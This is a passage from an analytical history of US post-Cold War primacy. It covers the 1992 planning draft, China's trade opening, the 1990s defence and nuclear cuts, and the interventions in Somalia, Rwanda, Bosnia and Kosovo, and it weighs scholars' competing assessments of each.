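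The link to Iraq is harder to establish. Mann reports that Khalilzad's draft raised the question of taking military steps to stop a state from developing weapons of mass destruction. The word "preempt" does not appear in the declassified pages, though the National Security Archive suspects that some of the blacked-out passages discussed such action. Mann also points to Cheney's 1993 remark that a measured use of force can sometimes "preclude a crisis", but in context Cheney was explaining that a decisive force need not be large, which is very different from planning an invasion.

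Khalilzad denies that the draft started any planning to invade Iraq and attributes the war to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account also includes some evidence against the idea that the 1992 plan led directly to the 2003 invasion. In 1991, before there was a plan for primacy, he and Wolfowitz wanted to help overthrow Saddam by arming the Iraqi rebels and shooting down his helicopters. Cheney, later the plan's main sponsor, refused.

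The officials' later actions are better evidence of their intentions towards Iraq. In 1998 Wolfowitz, Khalilzad and sixteen other conservatives urged Clinton to remove Saddam from power. By 2003 most of the eighteen held posts under President George W. Bush (Carnegie Endowment 2003). The same circle carried its ideas about American power from one administration to the next, but the planning document did not cause the Iraq war. At most, the military superiority it was meant to protect made the war possible.

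### The idea returns in 2002

Clinton's administration never formally adopted Cheney's strategy, but it kept America's alliances and a wide military lead. No rival on the Soviet scale appeared in the 1990s. The plan was only part of the reason, since Russia was too poor to compete and most other rich countries were content with American protection.

George W. Bush made the aim public policy. Cheney was now vice president, with Libby as his chief of staff, and Wolfowitz was deputy defence secretary. In June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the United States intended to keep military strengths "beyond challenge", making arms races pointless and limiting rivalry to trade and other peaceful pursuits. His National Security Strategy that September, better known for its doctrine of preventive war, called for forces strong enough to "dissuade potential adversaries from pursuing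 a military build-up" in the hope of equalling American power.

Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy was closer to the February 1992 draft than to Cheney's 1993 version, which was mostly about preventing hostile powers from dominating a region. Bush, like Khalilzad ten years earlier, wanted to discourage other states from even trying to compete. But he mentioned only potential adversaries, not the industrial allies, so the passage caused less offence abroad.

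### Why China was an exception

In the same years the United States helped its most likely rival grow. In November 1999 the Clinton administration agreed to terms for China to enter the World Trade Organization, which sets the rules for most international trade. In 2000 the House of Representatives voted by 237 to 197, and the Senate by 83 to 15, to give China normal tariff rates permanently. China joined in December 2001, nine months before Bush published his strategy. At market exchange rates, China's economy was then about 13 percent the size of the American one, and by 2015 it was about 60 percent.

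The 1992 planners gave little thought to China, which is not named in the excerpts the New York Times printed. Cheney covered both relations with China and the arming of Taiwan in a single sentence. He also cited a forecast that the economies of ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian states, would together reach $800 billion by the end of the century, over $100 billion more than China's. In 2000 China's output was about $1.2 trillion, roughly twice theirs.

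The planners' reasoning also had a gap. They expected a rival to gain the resources for global power by dominating a region, which American troops and alliances could prevent, but China gained them by growing inside its own borders. A Pentagon budget document offered no way to prevent that, and the officials who made trade policy had other aims. American companies wanted Chinese customers and cheap production. Clinton argued that membership in the World Trade Organization would open China's markets and that economic freedom would weaken the Communist Party's control.

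Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" during his election campaign, but he also supported its membership in the World Trade Organization, and after September 2001 he wanted its help against terrorism. In his 2002 National Security Strategy, he welcomed a strong and prosperous China but warned it against a military build-up. The United States continued to restrict arms and sensitive technology. In effect, it tried to limit China's military power while helping to expand the economy that would fund it.

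Some people saw the problem at the time. John Mearsheimer, a structural realist like Waltz, argued in 2001 that a rich China would try to dominate Asia and that the United States should want its growth to slow. It is not clear how much Washington could have done. China had received normal American tariff rates since 1980, subject to yearly renewal, and its economy was already growing fast before it joined the trade organisation. Europe and Japan would probably have kept trading with it. A refusal would also have punished China for what it might become and caused American firms and consumers an immediate loss.

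American policy changed only in the late 2010s. Donald Trump's first National Security Strategy, in 2017, described China as a challenger to American power, and he imposed broad tariffs the next year. His 2025 strategy called the earlier opening to China a mistake.

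## The military cuts of the 1990s

American forces were already shrinking while Cheney's staff were writing about how to stay ahead of every rival. Between the late 1980s and 2000 the United States cut its defence spending by more than a quarter, withdrew about two thirds of its troops from Europe and halved its stock of nuclear warheads, although no other state could have forced it to make any of these cuts.

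### The size of the cuts

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. Dollar amounts are adjusted for inflation to 2001 dollars, and the 2000 spending figures are estimates.

| Measure | 1980s | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a share of output | 5.6% (1989) | 3.0% | down 2.6 points |
| Defence spending | $413 billion (1989) | $299 billion | −28% |
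| Budget for buying weapons | $138 billion (1985) | $55 billion | −60% |
| Budget for military research | $46 billion (1985) | $39 billion | −15% |
| Active-duty troops | 2.17 million (1987) | 1.38 million | −36% |
| Active army divisions | 18 (1989) | 10 | −44% |
| Navy ships | 567 (1989) | 316 | −44% |
| Aircraft carriers | 15 (1989) | 12 | −20% |

The number of American troops in Europe fell from more than 300,000 in the late 1980s to about 100,000 by the mid-1990s.

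By 2000, defence spending was a smaller share of American output than at any time since before the Second World War. The share had fallen more sharply than spending in dollars because the economy had grown so much. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was still spending almost as much as in an average peacetime year of the Cold War.

The Pentagon protected research and made much deeper cuts to weapons purchases. It could stop buying many weapons for a few years because it had stocked up during the 1980s build-up and had fewer units to equip. It retired nearly half the fleet but kept most of its aircraft carriers.

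### From the Base Force to two regional wars

The cuts began before the Soviet Union collapsed. Colin Powell became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in October 1989 and soon proposed the Base Force, which would cut active forces to about 25 percent below their 1990 level. Bush announced the idea on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. Jaffe's official history for the Joint Staff, *The Development of the Base Force*, describes it as the first major shift in national military strategy since the late 1940s. The armed forces would shift their main focus from a global war with the Soviet Union to regional crises. They would keep fewer troops abroad and rely more on units that could deploy from the United States.

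The heads of all four services opposed Powell's Base Force plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force*, and Cheney approved it only once he was convinced that he could reverse the cuts. Powell saw its 1.6 million troops as the smallest force a superpower could manage with.

He had expected the long-term budget to shrink by 10 percent. But as the country slid into recession and the deficit grew rapidly, Bush and Congress agreed in October 1990 on a budget deal that required a 25 percent cut. Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner (2001) found that much of the extra saving came from cutting long-term modernisation, in *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, a summary of their research for the RAND Corporation.

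Clinton cut the military further. His first defence secretary, Les Aspin, carried out the 1993 Bottom-Up Review, which set forces about a third below their 1990 level. In March of that year, Powell told Congress that forces could safely fall below 1.6 million after all (Los Angeles Times, *Powell Embraces Lower Troop Threshold*, 1993).

Aspin needed a new way to decide how large the forces should be. He first considered "win-hold-win", which meant defeating one regional enemy while holding off a second, then defeating the second. Iraq and North Korea were the usual examples. After Congress and allied governments objected, the administration adopted a more demanding standard, the ability to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. However, the administration hardly changed the forces it had planned for win-hold-win.

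Critics attacked the review from opposite sides, though both assumed that the strategy and the forces did not match. David Isenberg (1994), an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, thought Aspin had exaggerated the threats to protect the Pentagon's budget, and would have reduced the commitments. Larson and his colleagues at RAND thought the forces were too small for what Clinton was asking of them, and wanted the government to acknowledge the full cost of its commitments. Peacekeeping and similar operations took up, by some accounts, as many troops as a major war, and the Pentagon kept moving money from new weapons to daily operations. It had expected to save $104 billion compared with Bush's plans, but saved only about $15 billion between 1994 and 1999.

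### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

Bush made the largest nuclear cuts outside any treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in July 1991. It didn't cover tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells and depth charges. The Soviet Union had many thousands of them, spread over several republics. In August hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and it became uncertain who would control these weapons if the country broke up.

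On 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would act at once and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. His measures and those that followed became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He made several changes:

- The United States would bring home all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy them. There were about 2,100, mostly in Europe, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016).
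- The navy would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft. Bush limited this to "normal circumstances", and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* interprets the phrase as reserving a right to put them back in a crisis.
- Strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles would come off alert, and work would stop on mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, as recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

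According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, the United States also planned to cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two thirds. It kept several hundred in Europe.

Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October, by promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, the warheads of tactical missiles and nuclear mines, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. In January 1992 Bush added cuts to long-range weapons programmes, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, renewed Gorbachev's promises the next day. According to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2022), Yeltsin pledged that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half its nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half its tactical weapons carried by aircraft. It would put the other half of the aircraft weapons in central storage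 if the United States did the same.

Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, found that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. This was faster than in any other period, and mostly because of these initiatives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, estimates that the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons.

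That figure is uncertain because nobody could check it. The promises were political rather than legally binding, and neither side agreed to inspections or had to declare how many weapons it started with. The United States could not count the warheads that Russia destroyed or learn how many it had moved into storage. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all of its promises, but they had no agreed procedure for settling the matter. A treaty might have provided one, but the Soviet Union would probably have dissolved before the negotiations were finished.

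Bush's cuts were a smaller concession than their size made them appear. A nuclear shell fired from western Germany could no longer reach any hostile country, and START already required the United States to retire the missiles he took off alert. According to the National Security Archive (2016), he was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. Still, he acted without waiting for a Soviet concession, and Moscow's quick response is some evidence that a leader's restraint can encourage others to follow. Gorbachev also had his own reasons, since he could no longer be sure of guarding the weapons.

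### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

Promises were of little use if Moscow couldn't afford to carry them out. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, worried that someone might steal or sell Soviet warheads, or that unpaid weapons scientists might work for other governments. In November 1991 they persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to reduce these risks. Earlier that month a proposal for $1 billion in aid, mostly humanitarian, had failed because many members did not want to send money to Moscow during an American recession.

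The Nunn–Lugar programme, officially Cooperative Threat Reduction, mostly supplied equipment and contractors rather than cash. It provided secure railway cars and containers for moving warheads, and later a large storage site for nuclear material from the warheads. American contractors and their local partners cut up bombers and submarines and blew up missile silos in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three countries gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil. The programme also helped pay for civilian research by former weapons scientists.

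American officials could see destroyed silos and bombers, but Russia did not let them watch it take its warheads apart, so the programme only partly made up for the lack of verification. By the time Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads. It took well under one percent of the American defence budget in a typical year.

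### How a smaller budget became a larger share

The United States cut its military budget by more than a quarter, but its share of world military spending rose because the rest of the world's combined spending fell by an even larger proportion.

In their 2001 survey, Sköns and colleagues estimated that world military spending in 2000 was roughly 40 percent below its 1987 level. If the 1987 total is set at 100 units, the 2000 total is about 60. The United States accounted for 37 percent of the 2000 total, or about 22 units. Its spending had fallen by 28 percent since 1987, so it must have spent about 31 units then. The Soviet Union spent about as much as the United States in the late 1980s, so its spending was also about 31 units. Russia's 6 percent share in 2000 comes to about 4 units.

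| | 1987 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 22 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 31 | 4 |
| All other countries | 38 | 34 |
| World | 100 | 60 |
| American share | 31% | 37% |

If Moscow had kept spending 31 units, the world total in 2000 would have been about 87, and the American share would have fallen to about 25 percent. It rose instead because the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Soviet figure is the weakest part of the example, because Soviet prices were not market prices and the government hid much of its spending. But a fall from 31 units to 4 is close to the estimate by Sköns, Courades Allebeck and colleagues (1998) that all the Soviet successor states together spent about a tenth as much in 1997 as the Soviet Union had in 1988. The United Nations' *Global military expenditures* gives a smaller drop for Russia, to about a fifth in 1998.

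North America's share of world military spending, almost all of it American, fell from about 43 percent in 1992 to 38 percent in 2000, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. After Russia's military budget had collapsed, further American cuts lowered the American share, while Asian countries spent more each year.

### Restraint or cheap dominance?

The cuts can look like restraint by a country that had no rival. The United States could have afforded to keep spending 5.6 percent of its output on defence, which would have widened its lead. Instead it cut well below the minimum that its top military officer had set, destroyed whole classes of weapons and helped its former enemy disarm safely.

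The motives for the cuts were mostly domestic. Bush and Clinton faced large deficits and voters who wanted a "peace dividend". *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s* (Henderson 2015) calculates that federal spending fell from 21.85 percent of output in 1990 to 18.22 percent in 2000, and that most of the reduction came from defence. The cuts also don't fit Ikenberry's idea of strategic restraint well, because the United States made few binding promises to keep its forces small, apart from the arms treaties it had signed with Moscow before the Soviet collapse.

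The United States also kept what it needed to act anywhere in the world: all its main alliances, about 100,000 troops in Europe and roughly as many in Asia, and a dozen carriers. Isenberg complained in 1994 that the Bottom-Up Review would hold spending at about 85 percent of the Cold War average even though no superpower threatened the country. According to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Military Spending by Foreign Nations*, the United States spent more on its military in 1997 than the next six countries combined, four of which were its allies.

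The evidence suggests that cutting conventional forces was a cheaper way for the United States to stay dominant, since the Soviet collapse allowed it to cut deeply without losing its lead. The nuclear initiatives are better evidence of restraint because Bush accepted the risk that Moscow would not reciprocate, although they also served American security.

### The domestic bargain

In *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, the historian Stephen Wertheim (2026) argues that Americans accepted primacy because it cost them little. In the 1990s, he writes, American politics settled on a bargain in which the country would bear "minimal costs to dominate a fundamentally unthreatening world". He put this more bluntly in a memorandum for the Miller Center's *2026 Ambassador William C. Battle Symposium on American Diplomacy* (2026): "America would police the world so long as ordinary citizens paid little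 price." He thinks the costs could have stayed low only if other states had kept siding with Washington or remained too weak to obstruct it.

Nobody put this bargain to a vote, and the budgets of the 1990s do not prove that it existed, because any country might cut its forces when its main enemy disappears. Wertheim also has a policy to defend, since he wants the United States to leave most of Europe's defence to Europeans and disentangle itself from the Middle East. The period when spending rose again is a better test.

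Military spending reached its lowest point in 1998 and began to rise before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the autumn of 1998 the service chiefs reported serious problems with readiness, meaning the ability of units to fight at short notice. The federal budget was moving into surplus by then, so Clinton and Congress were able to add $112 billion to the Pentagon's plans from fiscal year 2000 onwards without raising taxes or cutting other programmes.

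The September 11 attacks led to a much larger increase in defence spending. In February 2000 the Clinton administration had projected that defence would take 2.7 percent of output in 2005. It actually took close to 4 percent that year, and the share passed 4.5 percent in 2010, when American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Americans were willing to spend more when they felt threatened. But George W. Bush cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, borrowed to pay for the wars and did not bring back conscription, which fits Wertheim's claim that governments avoided asking most citizens for sacrifices.

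His evidence from the past decade is stronger. American governments have treated China and Russia as serious rivals, yet defence spending has grown more slowly than the economy. In 2024 a bipartisan commission created by Congress recommended raising defence spending from about 3 percent of output to Cold War levels of 5 to 17 percent. The commissioners admitted that this would require higher taxes and cuts to Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans. Neither presidential candidate that year campaigned on such a costly plan.

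## Humanitarian interventions in the 1990s and the genocide in Rwanda

Wertheim argues that Americans accepted primacy because they had to sacrifice little for it. The humanitarian crises of the 1990s are a good test of how much they were willing to sacrifice. In Somalia, Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo, the United States had few interests of its own, and no rival could have kept its forces out. It used force in all of them except Rwanda, where the most people died.

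### Somalia

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991. Fighting between clan militias helped turn a drought into a famine that killed perhaps 300,000 people, and the militias looted much of the food that relief agencies brought in. In November 1992 Bush, who had just lost the election, offered troops to protect the deliveries. The Security Council accepted on 3 December, and marines landed six days later. At the peak about 25,000 Americans were opening ports and roads and guarding convoys, and the militias mostly avoided fighting them.

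In May 1993 a smaller UN force took over. The Security Council, with the Clinton administration's support, had given it the much larger task of disarming the militias and helping to rebuild the state. In June, fighters loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. Clinton later sent special operations troops, under American rather than UN command, to hunt for Aidid.

On 3 October those troops raided a building in Mogadishu, the capital, to seize two of Aidid's aides. Somali fighters shot down two helicopters, and the battle lasted until the next morning. Eighteen American soldiers and several hundred Somalis died. Television showed a crowd dragging an American's body through the streets. Four days later Clinton sent reinforcements but promised to have American troops out by the end of March 1994.

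The United States could have sent enough troops to defeat Aidid's militia. But many members of Congress wanted to withdraw at once, and Clinton did not think the mission was worth more American deaths. The last of the main American force left Somalia less than two weeks before the killing began in Rwanda.

### PDD-25

The Clinton administration had been reviewing its peacekeeping policy since early 1993. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the number of UN peacekeeping troops grew from about 15,000 in 1988 to almost 80,000 in 1994, and spending rose thirteenfold to $3.3 billion. Fewer than 4 percent of the troops were American, but the United States paid almost a third of the bill. The review led to Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), which Clinton signed on 3 May 1994.

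The public version, the White House's *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), set stricter tests as the American role grew:

- Before voting for a UN operation, officials would consider whether it served American interests and had clear objectives, enough troops and money, and a realistic end. Traditional peacekeeping also needed a ceasefire and the consent of the parties.
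- Before sending Americans, they would also ask whether the risks were acceptable, whether the operation needed Americans to succeed, and whether Congress would support it.
- Before a large deployment likely to involve combat, they would want a plan to win decisively and a commitment to send enough forces.

A draft of PDD-25 was already circulating on 16 September 1993, more than two weeks before the battle of Mogadishu, although the directive is often described as a reaction to that battle (Itoh, 1993, *Notification of Principals Committee Meeting on PRD-13, Peacekeeping*). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Completes Policy on Peacekeeping* linked the final version to the administration's troubles in Somalia, Bosnia and Haiti. Somalia did not start the review, but it probably made the policy stricter.

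The directive also did not forbid a rescue in Rwanda. Officials were to weigh the factors together, including whether the consequences of doing nothing were unacceptable. Clinton signed it almost four weeks after the genocide began, by which time his administration had already voted to shrink the UN force there. But drafts of the same criteria had existed for months, and officials who wanted to stay out could easily cite them.

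### What Washington knew about Rwanda

Rwanda had a large Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. A peace agreement in August 1993 provided for shared power, and the UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within hours Hutu extremists in the army and militias began killing opposition politicians and Tutsi. They also murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers who were guarding the prime minister. The killing ended only when the RPF won the war in July.

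Estimates of the dead run from about 500,000 to more than a million. The political scientist Alan Kuperman uses the lowest figure in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*. He projected from the 1991 census that about 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide, then subtracted some 150,000 survivors. Other writers believe there were a million Tutsi, which would mean about 850,000 Tutsi deaths. Estimates of the Hutu dead are even less certain, from 10,000 to well over 100,000.

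Alison Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, argued that American officials knew enough within two days. A State Department briefing on 8 April showed that they knew soldiers were killing Tutsi, and not only in the capital, Kigali. A CIA study three months earlier had predicted half a million deaths if violence resumed. Kuperman replied that the study was a low-level paper in which mass killing was one of three scenarios. On 18 April, newspapers were still describing a civil war and reporting about 20,000 deaths, and Des Forges had not mentioned genocide in an article published the day before. He thinks Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April.

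American documents published by Ferroggiaro (2001) support parts of both accounts. On 11 April Pentagon officials warned that if the peace process failed, "hundreds of thousands of deaths" would follow. They expected the UN to withdraw and the United States to stay out "until peace is restored". They thought mass killing was likely and still did not propose to stop it, though their forecast does not prove that they knew a genocide was under way. By 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency was reporting that the army was committing genocide against Tutsi leaders, so ignorance can explain American inaction only in the first weeks.

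The United States had no troops in the UN force in Rwanda, but helped to shrink the force. On 12 April, Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the UN, suggested withdrawing most of the peacekeepers and leaving a "skeletal staff", according to a declassified cable reported by Amsterdam News (2014). Belgium then announced that it was withdrawing its battalion, the best in the force. On 15 April the State Department went further than Albright and told her mission to oppose keeping any peacekeepers in Rwanda. As a compromise, the Security Council voted on 21 April to cut the force to 270, though about 450 stayed.

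American officials spent much of May arguing over how to respond. At a Pentagon meeting on 1 May, someone warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something". State Department lawyers later concluded that using the word created no legal obligation, but Secretary of State Warren Christopher did not use it publicly without qualification until 10 June. The Pentagon rejected a proposal to jam the radio stations urging people to kill, saying that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive". It also resisted efforts by the State Department and the National Security Council to approve a UN force that might have to fight.

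The Security Council approved 5,500 troops on 17 May, but they were not all in place until September. An American diplomat recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that officials at one meeting in late May discussed what colour to paint the armoured vehicles. Clinton never called his senior advisers together to discuss the genocide, which left most decisions to officials below them.

### Could 5,000 troops have stopped the killing?

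Dallaire has said that he could have prevented most of the killing with 5,000 well-equipped troops and permission to use force. A panel of senior officers examined his claim in 1997. The resulting report, *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998), concluded that 5,000 troops, mostly from one country, could have "significantly altered the outcome" if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April 1994.

Dallaire's plan called for five infantry battalions. Two would fly into Kigali, secure the capital and silence the extremist radio. A third would enter from Uganda and move down through the east. The last two would then stop the killing in the northwest and west. Dallaire expected only scattered resistance, and thought the RPF would have no reason to keep fighting once the massacres ended.

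Some of the officers doubted this. The RPF was winning and might not stop. Soldiers would also struggle to tell genocide from civil war, and if they acted only against the killers, who were behind government lines, they would seem to be helping the RPF. These officers wanted to land the whole force at once, preferably by air, and stop all violence, including the RPF's advance. They still thought that about 5,000 troops would be enough.

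Kuperman's analysis began with the speed of the killing. Most Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums, where crowds with machetes could not easily overcome them. From about 13 April, soldiers and police arrived with guns and grenades. He estimated that about 250,000 Tutsi, half the eventual death toll, were dead by 21 April.

He then estimated how quickly American troops could have arrived if Clinton had given the order on 20 April. He assumed that covering the whole country would require a division of about 15,000 troops with 26,550 tons of equipment. Airfields in the region could handle perhaps 800 tons a day, so the airlift would take 33 days, or about 40 with delays at either end. Rangers could seize Kigali airport after four days and the force could control the capital after two weeks, but it would not stop the massacres in the countryside until the fourth or fifth week. He also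 considered two smaller operations.

| Operation | American force | End of large massacres in the area covered | Tutsi lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | about 15,000 troops | 15–25 May | 125,000 |
| South and west only, away from the civil war | 6,000 troops | 11 May | 100,000 |
| Air power only | no ground troops | uncertain | 75,000 |

The estimate for air power is the weakest, since it simply assumes that aircraft would have prevented half of the remaining killings. By the estimate for the south and west, the United States could have used well under half the troops of a larger intervention and saved almost as many people, because its soldiers would have reached the massacres sooner.

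His calculation depends heavily on the date of the order. But if Clinton had acted on 8 April, when Des Forges thinks he knew enough, troops on the same timetable would still not have reached the countryside until the first half of May. By the end of April, about two thirds of the victims were dead. An earlier order would have saved more people, but probably not most of them.

Des Forges had a better argument about the troops who were already there. Besides the UN force, about 1,000 French and Belgian soldiers flew in to evacuate foreigners, and 250 American marines waited across the border. According to Belgian military records, peacekeepers deterred killers when allowed to use their weapons. Angry telephone calls from foreign governments twice stopped attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a hotel in Kigali. Kuperman answered that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the evacuation troops five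 to one, and that 95 percent of Rwandans lived outside it.

Assessments also differed on how the killers would have responded to an intervention, a question that can't be settled now. One officer on Feil's panel, who had been in Rwanda, believed the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that nobody would intervene. Kuperman expected that news of an American landing would make the extremists kill faster, as they did when the RPF approached.

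By his calculations, a small force sent after 6 April was unlikely to have prevented most of the deaths. He agrees with Dallaire, however, that about 5,000 well-equipped troops already in Rwanda before April might well have prevented the genocide. Belgium asked for reinforcements in January and February 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the request, citing the expense and the danger to peacekeepers after Somalia. Their refusal was probably the most harmful effect of the Mogadishu battle.

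### Bosnia

The war in Bosnia began in April 1992, when the republic left Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces, armed and paid by Serbia, seized most of the country, besieged its capital, Sarajevo, and drove out or killed Muslims and Croats. About 100,000 people died in the war. American aircraft could reach Bosnia easily from bases in Italy, so the United States could have bombed Serb artillery from the first months.

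Bush left the war in Bosnia to the Europeans, and Powell opposed limited air strikes without a clear political goal. Both worried that bombing would fail and lead to a ground war. Clinton promised to do more during his campaign, and in May 1993 he sent Christopher to Europe to propose arming the Bosnian government and bombing the Serbs. Britain and France refused because they had peacekeepers on the ground whom the Serbs could attack or capture, and Clinton gave up the idea. NATO later threatened air strikes, but UN officials had to approve each one and seldom did.

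In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops took Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a "safe area", from a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers. They murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. By then staying out of the war had become risky for Clinton. He had promised that American troops would help evacuate the UN force if it had to leave, and the plan called for about 20,000 of them. Congress was also voting to end the arms embargo on Bosnia against his wishes. He might have had to send soldiers to cover a humiliating retreat in the year before an election.

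After a shell killed 43 people in Sarajevo, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces for about two weeks from 30 August, and no Americans were killed. The Serbs were already retreating before Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives, so nobody can say how much the bombing contributed by itself. In November American negotiators brokered an agreement at an air base in Dayton, Ohio. About 60,000 troops, a third of them American, went in to enforce it and met almost no resistance. Russia sent a brigade to serve with them.

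### Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting an Albanian insurgency drove several hundred thousand people from their homes. After peace talks failed, NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days. Russia and China would have vetoed a Security Council resolution authorising the war, so NATO did not ask for one.

In Kosovo in 1999, Clinton and the other 18 NATO leaders fought in a way that limited their own losses. Clinton announced on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and pilots usually stayed above 15,000 feet. No NATO soldier died in combat. But aircraft at that height could not stop Serbian police and soldiers, who expelled more than 800,000 Albanians after the bombing began and killed thousands. The bombing itself killed about 500 civilians, according to Human Rights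 Watch. President Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia gave in after NATO had widened its targets, begun to discuss an invasion and won Russian support for its main terms. NATO again relied on air power without ground troops in Libya in 2011.

Clinton's decision to go ahead without the UN shows that the Security Council could not stop a determined American president, but he still wanted NATO's approval. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity?*, a study based on interviews with senior American policymakers, found that avoiding soft balancing was not their main reason for seeking such approval. The study gives more weight to narrower concerns, including Congress. Clinton had reason to worry about Congress, since the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air war.

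### The Russian and Chinese reaction

Russia's prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington when he learned that NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia, and he turned his plane around over the Atlantic. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO and proposed a Security Council resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it, and twelve members voted against. Moscow then helped persuade Milošević to accept terms, but in June about 200 Russian soldiers occupied Kosovo's main airfield before NATO troops arrived. That month a large Russian military exercise ended with simulated nuclear strikes in response to a conventional attack from the West. Many Russians feared that NATO might one day bomb Russia over an internal conflict, such as the one in Chechnya. In 2014 Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to justify taking Crimea.

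On 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Yugoslav capital, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about twenty people. The United States apologised and said the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it. Many Chinese did not believe that such an advanced military could make so simple a mistake. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

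China had opposed the war before the embassy bombing. It regards Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as internal matters, and NATO had just attacked a state over its treatment of its own people. The bombing strengthened the case in Beijing for the weapons China had begun to acquire after the Taiwan Strait crisis. Yet neither China nor Russia broke off relations for long. China abstained in June when the Security Council approved the settlement, and in November it agreed with Washington on terms for joining the World Trade Organization.

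### Counting American interventions

Several researchers have tried to measure whether the United States used force more often once it had no rival. The last two rows of the table give yearly averages calculated from published totals.

| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years that great powers spent in wars between states (Monteiro) | 16% in 1946–89 | 59% in 1990–2011 |
| American interventions, including threats and displays of force (Tufts Now) | about 2 a year in 1946–89 | about 4 a year in 1990–2019 |
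| Entries in a Congressional Research Service list (Countercurrents) | about 1 a year to 1991 | about 8 a year in 1991–2022 |

Monteiro counted four such wars after 1989, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. His count excludes Somalia and Bosnia because they were not wars between the United States and another state. His comparison exaggerates the change in American behaviour because the Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought few wars of this kind. Counting only Korea and Vietnam, the United States was at war in about 13 of the 44 Cold War years, or 30 percent. On that basis, its share of years at war roughly doubled after the Cold War.

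Wohlforth (2012) called the measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Wars in those two countries do account for eleven of the thirteen years the United States was at war after 1989. He added that by most other measures, such as a person's chance of dying in war, the world after 1990 was unusually peaceful. Both can be right, because Monteiro's figures cover the leading state and Wohlforth's cover the whole world.

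The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University uses a much broader definition that includes threats and displays of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier near another country, as well as combat. It counts 393 interventions since 1776, 114 of them after 1989 (Tufts Now, 2023). *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) calls the increase puzzling, because a country with fewer serious threats should have less need to intervene. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) still found a significant rise after 1990 using a statistical model that allowed for earlier interventions and other likely causes.

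Countercurrents' *Why US Military Interventions Abroad Increased at a Time When Risks Decreased* (2024) reports the steepest increase in interventions, but it counted entries in the Congressional Research Service list, which is a poor basis for comparison. Many of the later entries are presidents' repeated reports to Congress on the same deployments, so one long mission can appear many times.

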